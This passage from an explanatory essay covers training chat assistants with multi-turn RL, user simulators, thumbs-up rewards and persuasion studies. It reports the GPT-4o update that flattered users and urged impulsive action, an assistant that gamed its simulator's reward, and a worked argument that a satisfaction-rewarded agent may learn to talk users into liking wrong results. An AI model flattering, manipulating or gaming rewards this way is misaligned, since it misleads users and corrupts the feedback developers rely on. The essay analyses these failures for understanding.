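Prompting alone helped less, partly because the model sometimes asked unnecessary questions. CollabLLM helped real users as well as simulated ones. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, it raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

Other methods more directly discourage models from answering too early. *ICPO* (2026) adds vague requests to RLVR training and makes the reward depend on whether the request was ambiguous. It reports an average improvement of 75% in multi-turn conversations. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) simulates entire conversations and also rewards the model for not answering when it doesn't yet have enough information.

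*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses self-distillation instead, with a teacher that sees the complete instruction and a student that receives it in pieces. After training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This is strong evidence that training can fix much of the problem Laban's team found. But the teacher needs a complete instruction, which a user who is still making up their mind can't supply.

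### Practising with simulated people

Most methods that reward a whole conversation depend on a user simulator, usually a language model prompted to play a person. These simulators tend to be more cooperative and write more clearly than real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by training copies of one small assistant with the same RL method and judges, changing only the simulator.

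One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model further trained on what real people wrote in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. The assistant trained with the instructed model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the WildChat model won 58%.

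The first assistant earned higher rewards during training, so it had learned to do well with its practice partner but not with people. Lewis's negotiators had failed in a similar way. Using a larger role-playing model didn't help, but using a larger model trained on real users did.

On WildBench, the choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work. The assistant that had practised with imitated users met 12.9 percentage points more of the judges' criteria in creative writing and 10.2 more in editing. In mathematics and coding, where misjudging the user does less harm because a problem has one correct answer, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

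CollabLLM also practised with a role-playing model, but it did better with people. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different assistants, tasks and rewards, and CollabLLM's simulator had instructions to copy the user's earlier style. Practising with a role-player can evidently help, but an improvement with simulated users doesn't guarantee one with real people.

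Simulators can also mislead developers who use them for testing. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks. An agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulators were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so testing with them could hide problems that particularly affect these customers.

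*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulated users consistently gave more positive feedback than the real ones, and more capable models didn't necessarily simulate users more realistically. Overly positive feedback is a serious problem if the simulator also supplies the reward, because an assistant can't learn to avoid annoying people from a simulated user that never gets annoyed.

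### When users supply the reward

Developers could avoid simulators by learning from real users after release, as Cursor Tab does. A programmer who accepts a suggested edit has usually found it useful, but a positive reaction to advice is harder to interpret. Suppose the user shows a chatbot the warm email and asks whether it is ready to send:

- "It's perfect!" may *satisfy* the user, even if Sam then misses the deadline.
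- "Sam may not notice the deadline" may disappoint the user but *help* them get the figures on time.
- "You don't really need the figures by Thursday" may *influence* the user to drop the deadline, whether or not that is good for them.

A reply can do all of these at once, but a reward for one can work against another. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

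One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because they can favour agreeable answers. The company didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

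A trial with a small number of users before release didn't reveal the problem, and they seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company has said it would add one.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users usually give a thumbs-up before they have acted on the advice. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought any use of thumbs-up data as a reward was risky. A thumbs-down is still useful, since it often means something went wrong. Developers have since had some success in reducing sycophancy where they can measure it, as Anthropic's automated researchers did in small models.

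### Persuasion is easier to score than help

A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot influenced someone can ask for their opinion before and after the conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this in experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four studies, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something non-political, the persuaders shifted opinions by this much:

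| Persuader | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. A reward for persuasion alone would therefore do little to make a model truthful.

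In the fourth study, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

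To make the AI persuasive, the researchers prompted existing models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to use strategies that had worked in earlier studies. They didn't use RL for this. The models had already been through RL for other purposes, but the experiments don't show how much that contributed to their persuasiveness.

It would be feasible to train a model specifically to persuade, because the change in a person's opinion can serve as a numerical reward. Hackenburg's team withheld most of the transcripts under a UK AI Security Institute policy, partly because someone could use transcripts with persuasion scores to train such a model. Persuasion is an open-ended conversational task that is much easier to score than giving helpful advice, although each attempt still takes a person's time.

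An agent that aims only for a satisfied user may also learn to persuade. In the earlier example, asking before writing the email was worth 0.9. Suppose that the agent guesses instead and, when it is wrong, talks the user into liking the result with probability $q$. Its expected reward is then

$$0.7+0.3q,$$

which beats asking if $q$ is above two thirds. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, and most people probably hold weaker views about the tone of an email.

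Good advice often changes what people want, so developers can't solve this by forbidding an agent to do so. A user who wanted a soft deadline and now wants a firm one may have learned something true about Sam or may have given in to a stream of confident claims, and could give the same thumbs-up in either case.
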